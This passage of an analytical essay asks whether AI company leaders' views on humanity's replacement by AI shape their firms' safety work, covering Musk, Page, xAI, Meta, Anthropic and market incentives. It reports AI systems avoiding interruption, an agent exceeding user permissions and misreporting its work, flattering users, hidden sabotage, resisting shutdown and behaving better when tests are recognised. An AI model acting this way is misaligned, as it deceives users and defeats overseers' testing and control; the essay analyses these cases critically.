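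Tegmark and Musk agree about the insult but interpret it differently. Tegmark describes Page as an optimist who expects free digital minds to behave well and could still care about humans, while Musk describes him as indifferent to human survival. Musk had a lot to gain from his version, since he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and wanted the jury to believe that he had founded OpenAI to protect humanity. OpenAI's lawyer suggested that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. Tegmark is a better source, but he isn't entirely neutral, because Musk gave his institute $10 million in 2015.

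Page does not appear to have given his own account in public. Nobody outside his circle knows whether he would accept the deaths of living people or was just enjoying an argument at a party.

The date is also uncertain. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk places the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in 2013. If that is right, Page already held this view when Google, under his leadership, bought the AI company DeepMind in January 2014.

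DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board as part of the company's sale to Google, and Google agreed. Three years later, the Guardian was still asking who sat on the board, and Google had not said. Cade Metz, a New York Times reporter, has described the board's first meeting, held in 2015 at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, with Musk as a member. The board seems not to have met again. This looks like a leader letting a safety promise lapse, but it also has an innocent explanation. Musk helped found a rival laboratory within months of that meeting, and any chief executive would have hesitated to keep briefing him.

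Meanwhile, DeepMind's safety research grew. In 2016, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong published *Safely Interruptible Agents*, which studied a side effect of off switches. A system that learns from rewards gets none while it is off, so it may learn to avoid being interrupted. They showed that one common learning method, Q-learning, does not end up with this bias, and that another, Sarsa, needs only a small change to avoid it.

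*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei co-wrote at Google in 2016, helped make alignment a respectable subject for machine learning researchers. Amodei now runs Anthropic. In 2017, DeepMind and OpenAI researchers taught systems to do what people wanted. They showed people pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and asked which they preferred. A second system learned to predict those preferences, and its predictions became the first system's reward. Developers later used the same idea to train chatbots. DeepMind also released a set of small test worlds in 2017, one of which checks whether a system interferes with its own off switch.

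Page's company was therefore paying for research on off switches, although he reportedly objected to restraining digital minds. Perhaps he didn't hold that view firmly, or he did but let DeepMind choose its own research. He had the power to interfere, since he and his co-founder Sergey Brin controlled a majority of Alphabet's votes.

Google's record under Page is therefore weak evidence against the claim, because the research needed few of the company's resources. Alphabet had about 119,000 employees when Page stepped down, so even a safety team of 50 would have been less than one in 2,000 of them. Google also had no system then that anyone seriously expected to escape human control. Page never had to choose between a valuable launch and a safer one, the decision his belief should have affected most.

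### Musk's words

On 3 August 2014, Musk posted, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." He added that this was, unfortunately, increasingly probable. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* sets this post beside one from 2 April 2025, in which Musk wrote that "it increasingly appears that humanity is a biological bootloader for digital superintelligence". His forecast had barely changed in eleven years, but the later post didn't express hope that it was wrong or call it unfortunate.

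Between the two posts, Musk often said that he feared for humanity. He co-founded OpenAI in 2015, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. He had incorporated xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared.

Musk's tone was different by February 2026, when Patel and businessman John Collison interviewed him. The blogger thezvi quotes the exchange at length in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. Musk thought it foolish to assume that people could control AIs a million times as intelligent as all humans together. He wanted intelligence and consciousness to spread, and said this would "ideally" include humans. He also called himself "very pro-human" and said he wanted people to be "along for the ride". The blogger, a persistent critic of AI developers, concluded that Musk was not quite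 a successionist, because he would prefer humans to survive, but was "not all that torn up about it".

In July, Musk told The Economist that superintelligence was now inevitable and that there was no point in trying to stop it, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). In RTVI's Russian account of the same interview, *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»*, the interviewer reminded Musk that a year earlier he had put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10–20%. Musk replied that the risk was still not zero, but that even if a button existed that would stop AI development, people probably should not press it.

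Musk's usual excuse for racing is that nobody can stop the race, but the button would stop it. If that were his only reason, he should want to press it. His refusal means that he expects benefits large enough to justify the danger, gives human extinction less weight than most people do, or both. As Bostrom's comparison with risky surgery shows, someone who cares about every living person could also refuse.

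On 5 October 2026, Musk posted the sentence calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars a "great success condition" for a biological bootloader. He was replying to a supporter who had pointed out that he was already using the term "SI" in 2014, so he was probably thinking of his old post. Torres collected some of the reactions. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, called the post terrifying. Dean Ball took Musk to be claiming that people were building a successor species, though Ball works for OpenAI, which Musk had taken to court. Mother Jones took him to mean that AI would trample humanity on its way to the stars, which goes well beyond what he wrote. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) gives a milder reading, that Musk had recast his old warning but still worried about safety.

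Two later interviews support the milder reading. On 20 October, Musk told Isaacson that AI still threatened human survival. According to another Chinese translation, Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that no individual could halt the race, so he preferred taking part to watching because a participant might be able to correct the technology's course.

In the Tablet interview on 1 December, the interviewer asked Musk whether it would be a tragedy if humanity were only a bootloader. Musk repeated that machines would far outnumber people but said that humans should remain, partly as a backup, because nobody knows how robust digital intelligence is. He also hoped for a future like the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where powerful AIs look after people and help them flourish. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026), a Romanian report of the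 interview, says that he wished for humanity and AI to thrive together. According to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция*, when asked what he wanted for Christmas, he wished for a bright future in which people travel among the stars.

Musk has said repeatedly that he wants humans to survive, and these statements don't show that he is indifferent to it. They do show that he has come to accept the loss of human control as a fact, where he once treated it as a disaster to prevent. The December interview came two months after a public backlash, so what he said then may be kinder to humans than his private view. But the interview is probably still better evidence of his view than the October post, because it lasted an hour and the post is a single sentence.

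### xAI's conduct

The critics' claim would gain support if xAI had taken alignment seriously while Musk feared that AI would replace humans, and neglected it once he had accepted that prospect. The order of events doesn't fit that pattern very well.

| Date | What Musk said | What happened at xAI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Signed the letter calling for a pause | Musk incorporated the company |
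| April–May 2025 | Called humanity a bootloader, without regret | Missed its own deadline for a final safety framework |
| September 2025 | | Dismissed an engineer who says he had raised safety concerns |
| February 2026 | Humans will not stay in control but should come along | Lost its head of safety; former staff described safety work as dead |
| October 2026 | Called the spread of superintelligence a success | No known change |
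| December 2026 | Hoped that humans and AI both flourish | No known change |

xAI had a poor reputation for safety before any of Musk's recent remarks. The AI Safety Index gave it a D− in December 2024, four months before he dropped the word "unfortunately". In February 2025, the company published a draft of its safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers it will test for and what it will do about them. It promised a final version within three months and did not publish one until August.

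In a lawsuit, former xAI engineer Devin Kim alleges he complained repeatedly that the company was failing to prioritise safety while developing its chatbot, Grok. He also alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give a presentation on safety to its leaders. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the case in June. Kim has a financial interest in these allegations.

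In February 2026, Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led xAI's research and safety efforts, announced he was leaving. Nolan (2026) counted two co-founders and at least six other researchers who left within a few weeks, in *X-odus*. Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to "improve speed of execution", according to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*. Two former employees gave The Verge a different explanation. One called safety "a dead org at xAI", and the other said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company".

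Musk replied on X when thezvi posted these quotations, writing that "everyone's job is safety" and that a safety department would be a powerless fake meant to reassure outsiders. He said Tesla and SpaceX had no safety team and made the safest car and the safest rocket. thezvi objected that both companies employ people specifically to work on safety. Musk had not disputed the main point, that xAI had no safety department.

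Both of The Verge's sources were anonymous, and they complained mostly about sexual content, missing filters and engineers who released changes without review. Those are failures of content filtering and product testing, so they are weak evidence of whether Grok's goals match anyone's intentions. One source said that to Musk, safety means censorship. If so, he may have cut the safety team because he disliked filters, and whatever alignment work the team did ended as a result. He could have made that choice while caring deeply about human survival.

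xAI's safety record was therefore weak before Musk's tone changed. It may have worsened in 2025 and early 2026, while he was growing more relaxed about replacement, but those were also years in which the company was trying to catch up with larger rivals and preparing to join SpaceX. In mid-2025, xAI had even parted with an employee, Michael Druggan, over views friendlier to replacement than Musk's were at the time.

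The latest index grades are based on evidence from before the October 2026 post, and nobody seems to have published a newer measure of xAI's safety work. Mother Jones asked xAI whether successionism was company policy and got no immediate reply. Two months would be too short to show much, because a company's autumn computing budget usually reflects decisions its leaders made in the spring or earlier.

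### Leaders who say they fear extinction

In May 2023, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Musk did not sign it, and neither did Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety organised the statement. (Hendrycks became an adviser to xAI that summer, which is worth remembering when he argues that the most dangerous philosophy is to be found at Anthropic.)

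Signing required no sacrifice, but the three signatories' companies all rank above Meta in the AI Safety Index, and Meta ranks above xAI. If signing had no connection with the grades, the signatories would still take the top three of these five places one time in ten. The connection may well be real, but signing mostly reflects whether a leader thinks extinction is likely enough to worry about. A leader can refuse to sign because he thinks the danger is imaginary. Musk is the exception in this group, because he put the danger at 10–20% and xAI still came last.

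The signatories have also gone back on promises. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy that pledged to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic dropped its promise although what Amodei said about extinction had stayed much the same. At xAI, the leader's statements changed, but the company's weak record did not change much. Neither case is what we would expect if a leader's attitude to human survival were the main influence on the company. However, dropping a promise is not the same as cutting a budget, and Anthropic did stop some of its training for safety reasons later that year.

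Down To Earth gives three reasons why people who fear extinction keep building AI. They believe that the benefits outweigh the risk, that nobody can learn to make a dangerous system safe without building one, and that someone less responsible will build one first if they slow down. None of these reasons requires indifference, and Musk has used versions of the first and third.

Meta is harder to classify. On 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". He wanted technology that would give all humans more agency, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. The next day he added that he and Zuckerberg had made safety a top focus, including by "delaying the launch of Muse for months". Muse is Meta's main family of AI models. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence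 Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces the post, in which Wang also says that Meta is investing more in safety every day.

A delay of several months is expensive, so this could be good evidence. But the account comes from the executives who want credit for the delay. Wang did not say what it cost, what the tests had found, or whether Muse would have been ready without it. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang also never said that Meta would slow down or stop, or that the government should make it do so.

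Wang mentioned that Zuckerberg had asked all developers to devote most of their computing power to customers rather than to self-improving AI. Doing so might make loss of control less likely. It would also suit Meta, which has billions of customers and has been behind other developers in automating research.

Wang joined Meta only in 2025, so his views can't explain its low grades before then. For years, Meta's best-known voice on AI was Yann LeCun, who thinks there is no chance of extinction. Zuckerberg controlled the company throughout. If Meta's safety work is now improving, as Wang says, the cause could be his influence or that Meta's models have become more dangerous.

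### Does belief drive conduct?

xAI is the best example for anyone who thinks that it does. Musk has nearly complete control of the company, he is the most relaxed of the five leaders about humans losing control, and the company has the worst grade. According to one of The Verge's sources, people survived at xAI by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants". If any leader's philosophy could reach the safety budget directly, his could.

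We can't measure leaders' beliefs very well. If Musk's fear for humanity in 2014 was partly for show, as OpenAI's lawyer implied, then perhaps nothing changed in 2025 except his willingness to say what he thought. In that case, his belief could have weakened xAI's safety work from the beginning, and the order of events would not be evidence against such an effect. We also know Page's belief only from other people. Poor measurements of belief tend to make any real connection between belief and conduct look weaker than it is, so the weak pattern among these companies is not good evidence that the beliefs are harmless.

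### Does conduct drive belief?

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that work on AI comes first, and the successionist belief follows because it relieves the discomfort of doing that work. Kulveit writes that such a belief needs to let builders see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and expect a good future. Kulveit expects the pressure to adopt it to be strongest on people close to the work, and to increase as very capable AI gets nearer.

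Musk fits this prediction fairly well. He regretted the bootloader in 2014, when he did not run an AI company, and called its success "great" in 2026, when he did. He told The Economist that he had decided to look on the bright side because nobody could stop AI. According to RTVI, he also admitted that his own efforts had sped it up. He had founded OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic had then split off from OpenAI, but he had not intended the acceleration that followed. He summed up his position as "If you can't beat them, join them." Having helped speed up AI without meaning to would give him a lot of discomfort to relieve.

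He could also have changed his mind without any need for comfort. The Arena essay interprets the 2025 post as written by someone who gave up after a decade of looking for a way to keep humans in charge. Anyone who concludes that replacement is inevitable has a reason to look for something good in it, whether or not they build AI. To separate the two explanations, we would need to compare him with people who reached the same conclusion but did not work in the industry. If they became just as cheerful, building AI would not be the cause.

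Page fits Kulveit's account less well, because he seems to have held his view before he had much to feel guilty about. He was defending digital life by 2015 at the latest, when superintelligence seemed distant and few people blamed Google for endangering anyone.

Kulveit's account also has trouble explaining differences between companies. The popular justifications it describes include that it is better for "the good guys" to develop AI and that people have to be close to the work to make it safe. Anthropic's founders could have used either one, and Musk told Isaacson something similar in October. If worried and unworried leaders all have a justification for continuing, those justifications can't explain why one company does more for safety than another, though they may explain why none of them stops.

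### Competition and optimism

A leader's philosophy and the company's conduct may both result from something else, most obviously the race. Being in the race can't by itself explain why Anthropic and xAI behave differently, but their positions in it might. In one version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which each team knows only its own capability, weak teams skimp on safety and strong ones don't. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have mostly been ahead, and they have the best grades. Meta and xAI have mostly been behind, and a former xAI employee described the company as "stuck in the catch-up phase". Position in the race predicts the order of the five companies about as well as signing the extinction statement does, without requiring a judgment about Musk's philosophy.

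Page's belief may have reduced safety more by increasing competition across the industry than by changing work inside Google. By Musk's account, Page's remarks led him to start a second laboratory, which led to a third, and Musk later started a fourth. Comparing Google's safety work with its rivals' would miss the effect of this added competition.

Optimism about alignment could also produce both the philosophy and the neglect. Musk's theory of how to make AI safe requires little investment. He wants to build a system that cares about truth and is curious about the universe. He argues that such a system would find humans more interesting than rocks, so it would want to see what becomes of them. He told Isaacson that forcing a model to accept two contradictory claims risks driving it mad. His example was HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills its crew because it has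 orders to take them to their destination and to hide the purpose of the trip.

Someone who believed this would put effort into making a model honest and see little need for a department to supervise it. They could also be calm about losing control. The belief explains xAI's organisation and Musk's tone without assuming any indifference to human survival.

The theory is weak. The February blog post points out that humans would have to be more interesting than anything else an AI could make with the same energy and matter, a much harder standard than being more interesting than rocks. An AI might also decide to make people more interesting in ways they would hate, and one that wanted to know what becomes of humanity could find out quickly by causing human extinction. But a leader can be sincerely wrong about alignment, and Page's confidence that free digital minds would turn out well was another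 kind of optimism.

Fatalism has a similar effect to indifference, and a leader who cares deeply about humanity can still be a fatalist. Wang called the idea that superintelligence is inevitable "lazy thinking" and wrote that leaders matter more than ever. Musk thinks no individual can stop superintelligence.

Of these explanations, optimism and position in the race seem to fit the record best. They account for both Page, who was confident and did no visible harm to safety research when Google was far ahead, and Musk, who is confident about his own method and whose company is behind. Indifference may also contribute at xAI, but the company's behaviour can be explained without it.

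### Chance

With only a few companies, a pattern can arise by chance. If one of five leaders accepted replacement, his company would rank last one time in five even if his belief had no effect. If two of the five accepted it, their companies would take the bottom two places one time in ten. That is the lowest probability possible with five companies, so even a ranking that perfectly matched the leaders' beliefs could not meet the usual scientific standard of one in twenty. With ten companies and two such leaders, a perfect match would happen by chance only one time in 45.

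Even these figures overstate the evidence for the critics' view, because they depend on the assumption that we chose the leaders before looking at the companies. People pay much more attention to Musk's philosophy because of what his chatbot has done in public. The head of a careful company could have said the same things in an interview and attracted little notice.

### What studies of other chief executives found

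Researchers who study other industries can compare hundreds of companies. Three well-known studies examine whether chief executives' personal values affect corporate social responsibility, a broad term for what companies do about the environment, employees, diversity and communities.

*Political Ideologies of CEOs* (Chin, Hambrick and Treviño, 2013) studied 249 American chief executives. It measured their politics by their political donations in the ten years before they got the job, so the job could not have caused the politics. Companies under liberal chief executives improved more on social responsibility than those under conservative ones. The difference was greater where the chief executive had more power relative to other senior managers. Liberals also kept up their efforts when profits were poor, while conservatives tended to wait until the company could afford them.

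*Are Red or Blue Companies More Likely to Go Green?* (Di Giuli and Kostovetsky, 2014) estimated the effect in dollars. It compared companies by the political leanings of their founders, chief executives and directors, and of the states where they were headquartered. Democratic-leaning companies spent an estimated $20 million a year more on social responsibility than Republican-leaning ones, or roughly 10% of net income. Among the large companies in the S&P 500, the difference was $80 million. The study found no evidence that companies earned the money back through higher sales, which suggests that leaders were spending it on what they valued.

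Both studies have the same weakness. A liberal company in a liberal city may choose a liberal chief executive and would have spent the money under anyone. *Shaped by Their Daughters* (Cronqvist and Yu, 2017) avoids most of this problem by looking at whether chief executives had daughters. A child's sex is close to random, and no board picks a chief executive for having daughters. Companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9.1% higher on social responsibility than the median company. The result held in tests that used only the sex of the first child and in tests that used changes of chief executive. The effect was strongest for diversity but extended to the environment and the treatment of employees.

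These studies are good evidence that a leader's private values affect how a company spends its money. The finding about power is especially relevant because Musk and Zuckerberg have far more control over their companies than a typical chief executive does, so their values should matter more.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. Most of the companies in these studies were established and could run a modest programme without losing their place in the market. An AI developer that delays a model might lose its place in months. Social responsibility also costs a leader money for other people's benefit, whereas preventing a catastrophe benefits the leader too. The researchers relied on outside ratings that partly reward companies for having and publishing policies, so a rating can rise without much changing inside the company. None of them studied a value as unusual as being at peace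 with the end of humanity. Liberals and conservatives disagree about how much a company owes to others, but nearly all of them want humanity to survive.

Even a 10% cut in safety spending because of a leader's values would be worth worrying about. In the spending model, cutting the caring leader's safety budget by that much, from $7.8bn to $7.0bn, would raise the residual risk by almost half, from 0.1% to about 0.15%. An outsider who can't estimate any AI company's alignment spending to within a factor of two couldn't detect the cut.

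## What customers, investors and reputation demand

A leader who didn't care whether humanity survived would still not want to sell an AI that ignored instructions, lied about its work or deleted a customer's files, because customers would stop paying for it. Making a model do what its users intend is alignment work, so even an indifferent leader has a commercial reason to fund some of it. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Dario Amodei told Fortune that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that avoiding disaster requires the same qualities. If he is right, a leader's philosophy might matter little, since customers would demand most of the necessary work anyway.

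### How a market pays for safety

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, sets out this argument and its limits. Buyers who prefer safe products and can tell which ones are safe will pay less for a dangerous product or refuse to buy it. An accident also damages the seller's reputation and may bring lawsuits or stricter regulation. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years should therefore treat much of the harm its product could do as a cost to itself.

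For simplicity, Askell and colleagues mostly assume that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but they call it a kind of worst case because people's other motives usually favour safety. Such a company is very similar to one whose leader is indifferent to human survival, so their paper is a good guide to what that leader would do. But a leader who thinks it is wrong to control AIs could be worse for safety than the company they assume.

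The argument depends on both the company and its customers knowing how dangerous the product is. Passengers can't evaluate an aircraft's software, and customers are even less able to evaluate an AI model whose decisions its own developers struggle to explain. An overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even if it wants to please its customers.

The argument also assumes that the company pays for the harm it causes. Lawsuits can make it compensate people who never bought the product, such as a pedestrian hit by a car with faulty brakes, but a major AI accident could cost more than the company is worth.

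Sudden progress in AI could further weaken customers' influence. Askell and colleagues consider a company whose system is more than ten years ahead of everyone else's at cyberattack and defence. The company might gain more from using the system against its competitors than from selling it, and customers would have no chance to complain beforehand.

### A model that users liked too much

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it excessively agreeable. It praised bad ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. Users mocked it online, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April. No law required the withdrawal, and a leader's view of humanity's future hardly matters to such a decision, because a chatbot that calls every business plan brilliant embarrasses the company that made it.

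Customers had also helped cause the problem. In a post on 2 May, OpenAI said that it had started training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Before the launch, some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it on the basis of their reaction, a decision it later called wrong.

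People also remained fond of GPT-4o after the withdrawal, and when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. They may have missed its warmth more than its flattery. Still, the episode is a problem for Amodei's argument, because what people enjoy in a short conversation can differ from what they would want after thinking about it. Businesses that use AI to write software may be better judges, because they can check whether their programs work.

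### An agent that exceeded its permissions

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 is a better example of customers and alignment researchers wanting the same thing. The company had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, tests showed that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It sometimes used outside tools without asking permission, even when this could be unsafe, and its descriptions of what it had done were less reliable than its predecessor's.

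In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain also said that OpenAI wants to avoid "model laziness", where an agent gives up instead of pushing through obstacles, but that an agent that pushes too hard will ignore its limits.

An ordinary customer would dislike both faults. Someone who can't trust an agent's account of its work has to check everything, which removes much of the reason for using an agent. The same faults in a far more capable system could lead to people losing control of it. So commercial pressure can lead developers to fund work that matters to human survival, even when nobody involved is thinking about survival.

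The cancellation was probably expensive. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that it came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it can recover some of its investment by reusing the cancelled model's base model. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that later versions of GPT-6 will be built on it, after further training that rewards the right behaviour.

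OpenAI had other reasons to be careful that month. It was still dealing with the Hugging Face attack, and Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes give up a launch because of an alignment failure, but weak evidence about Sam Altman's values, since an indifferent leader in his position could easily have made the same choice.

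### What Grok's failures cost

xAI's chatbot, Grok, has failed more publicly than any of its main rivals. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, suspended Grok's text replies for a while and apologised on 12 July. It blamed new instructions, active for 16 hours, that had told Grok not to worry about offending people and had led it to copy the tone of extremist users.

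xAI seems to have lost only a few weeks with one customer over the posts. On 14 July, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, including xAI. Wired reported in August that another agency, the General Services Administration, had dropped xAI from a planned deal because of the posts. By late September, that agency had signed an agreement to offer Grok across the federal government for 42 cents per organisation. At that price, the contract was worth more as advertising than as revenue.

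The second scandal lasted longer. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok to make sexualised images of women and sometimes children, which spread on X. One group of researchers estimated the total at about 3 million images, according to CNA's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market*. In January, xAI said it had added measures to block requests for sexualised images of real people. Reuters found in February that Grok would still make them when told the people had not consented, and NBC News found more of these images in April.

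SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, had to disclose the damage when it prepared to go public. It had set aside $530 million for possible losses in lawsuits, some over Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, a Wired article from May. It also told investors that it had lost access to some markets and might lose more. Advertising sales fell by $100 million in the first quarter, though SpaceX blamed changes to its advertising tools.

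Revenue from subscriptions to Grok and X rose by $177 million in the same quarter. Anthropic had also agreed to pay SpaceX $15 billion a year to use its data centres, and the whole $530 million is less than two weeks of those payments. Anthropic needs the chips and has no reason to care how Grok behaves, so a large part of SpaceX's AI business doesn't depend on Grok's reputation.

SpaceX still offered Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes at the time of the filing, though it warned that they carried "heightened risks, including reputational harm". Musk advertises that Grok has fewer restrictions than its rivals, and some customers pay for it for that reason. A reputation for recklessness may help attract those customers.

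Most of this evidence concerns content filters, not alignment. But if millions of visible and sometimes illegal images did xAI so little harm, customers are unlikely to punish an alignment failure they have never seen.

### Failures that customers don't see

Customers notice common faults but can easily miss rare ones. Suppose that a model secretly sabotages one task in a million. A business that gives it 10,000 tasks a year has about a 1% chance of encountering sabotage that year, and may not recognise it. If the model does a billion tasks a year across all customers, it will sabotage about 1,000 of them. The developer could spend heavily to cut that number to ten, and almost none of its customers would see a difference.

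The worst AI failure may have no precedent and happen only once. People learn which cars are dangerous from crashes and recalls, and manufacturers that want to sell more cars respond. But if an AI permanently took control, nobody could switch to a safer brand. Customers would have to pay in advance to prevent an accident that had never happened, relying on experts who disagree about how likely it is.

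Customers have even less influence over models they don't use. Jain said OpenAI has a particularly high bar for safety and alignment when it releases a model to users, which implies a lower one for models that stay inside the company. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, and it became public because the agents broke into somebody else's computers. If they had misled only OpenAI's researchers, outsiders might never have found out.

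Internal models are also becoming more important to the business. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public, thezvi concludes that the company's core plan is to have its AI improve its AI, and says Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if this does not work. Customers would see only the last model in a chain built this way. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic also warned that a model could pass on its faults to later models in ways "difficult to detect or remediate".

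Customers could rely on safety tests instead of their own experience, but some models can detect when they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction or withholding important information. In tests of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

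Some of that apparent thirtyfold improvement may disappear when nobody is testing. The models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found evidence that awareness of a test causes models to behave better. During one experimental training run, the share of cases with such mentions rose from 2% to 20.6%. Actual awareness could be higher, since a model might recognise a test without writing that down.

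Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks but behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of its tests, testers will measure a 4% misbehaviour rate. If it recognises nine-tenths, they will measure 0.5%, although the model is no safer. Customers would eventually notice obvious misbehaviour. But if the misbehaviour was well hidden, a developer whose model had learned to recognise tests could advertise the same score to customers as one that had fixed its model.

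A leader who cares about human survival has a reason to find out whether a model scored well on an alignment test because it is aligned or because it recognised the test, even if the answer discredits a good result. An indifferent leader has much less reason to pay for tests that models can't recognise. Spending on such tests would therefore be better evidence of a leader's motives than a high score.

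### The cost of being late

Customers also want better models soon, and they switch quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which the blogger thezvi considers disappointing because it had been growing even faster. Thezvi mostly attributes the slowdown to Anthropic's models being weaker when OpenAI's new one was impressive, though seasonal demand and customers' worries about data storage may also have contributed.

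Askell and colleagues warn that this pressure can lead to the kind of race Armstrong and colleagues modelled, in which companies cut safety work to keep up with each other. In the worst case, they keep cutting until winning is barely worth the risk to the winner.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market first, yet they don't usually race in this way. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulators, courts and customers together make it too costly to sell an unsafe drug. They acknowledge that being first is not always an advantage, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's mistakes. The race is weaker where this is true, but AI developers behave as though being first is an advantage for them.

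Their contracts make waiting even harder. Anthropic has promised to pay about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to Wall Street Journal reporting that thezvi quotes, and it can't cancel most of the agreements. That is roughly $1 billion a week, whether or not it has a new model to sell. A delay doesn't waste all of this money, because existing customers and researchers still use the chips. But a leader who had planned to pay for the chips with income from a new model would be under financial pressure every week of the delay.

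A customer can also punish a developer for being too strict. In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, clashed over how the military could use Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that by June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work away from Anthropic's models. The dispute was about permitted uses rather than alignment. Even so, an AI company's leader could reasonably conclude that refusing a large customer is riskier than embarrassing one, because the same department had signed a contract with xAI six days after the MechaHitler posts.

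### What investors learn

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public has to describe the risks to its business. Anthropic's filing of 26 October 2026 devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks. SpaceX's somewhat shorter filing had devoted 38. The difference may partly reflect Anthropic's greater concern about AI, but page count is a poor measure of sincerity. Disclosing a danger helps protect a company from investors who might later sue it for hiding that danger, so lawyers would list it even if the company's leader were indifferent to human survival.

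Some of the admissions are still useful. Anthropic wrote that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that its models might resist shutdown. It also made an admission that a company trying to reassure customers would rather not publish. An earlier draft acknowledged that models' awareness of tests was "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

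In the draft, Anthropic called its safety work "resource-intensive" and its returns uncertain, but did not say how much it spends on that work, which is the figure that would help most. It had said separately that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July. That is more than most developers have disclosed, but it covers a single week and does not separate alignment from other safety work. Investors are in a good position to demand a yearly figure for alignment alone.

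Investors don't seem to have needed one before buying. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The shares closed 17% higher on their first day of trading (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), even though the American market was at a seven-month low.

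Investors who ignored the risk of extinction were not necessarily careless. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically if AI kills everyone. Every other investment would become worthless too, so someone choosing between Anthropic and a supermarket chain can ignore that risk. The same investor should worry about a smaller accident that ruins Anthropic and leaves the supermarkets open. Share prices can therefore push a company to prevent embarrassing or expensive failures, but they hardly reflect the risk of extinction.

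Insurers normally charge dangerous companies more. Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic accident could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and possibly for the whole insurance industry. Without insurance for such accidents, the company would not learn from a rising premium that it was becoming more dangerous.

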